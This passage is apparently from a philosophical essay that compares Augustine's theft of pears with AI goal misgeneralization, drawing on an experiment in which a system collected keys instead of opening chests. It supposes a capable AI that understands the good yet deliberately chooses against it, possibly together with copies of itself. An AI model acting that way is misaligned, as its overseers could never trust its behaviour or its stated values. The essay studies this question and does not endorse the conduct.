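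Augustine's standard of right order carries over in form. Marklund and colleagues judge their system by a true reward that does not depend on what the system pursues, which is why they can call it a failure to stop at the means. But this true reward is whatever the human wants. If Simon owned the system, its true reward might be coins, and a perfectly obedient system would pile them up for him, even though Simon's own love of coins would be wrong by Augustine's standard.

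### Could a machine steal pears?

Even if better reward functions and training gave an AI system the right end, Augustine's theft of the pears suggests that a capable agent might understand what is good, reflect on its own values and still choose against them, perhaps for the pleasure of doing so. Augustine says he would not have stolen the pears alone, and AI systems can also act in groups, often with copies of themselves.

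One reply is that a system that chose against the good never had the right values. But saying so after every failure makes the claim impossible to test, and it doesn't help people decide beforehand whether to trust a system. The worry is no easier to test, since no record of good behaviour could prove that an agent will never choose against the good. The worry also depends on Mann's reading of the theft as wrongdoing for its own sake. If the boy wanted his friends' approval or a feeling of power, he was pursuing an apparent good, and designers could at least look for similar attractions in a machine.

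The system that collected useless keys is not like the boy in the orchard, because nothing in the experiment suggests it understood that it should be opening chests. To resemble him, it would have had to know this and collect the keys because it was supposed to be doing something else.
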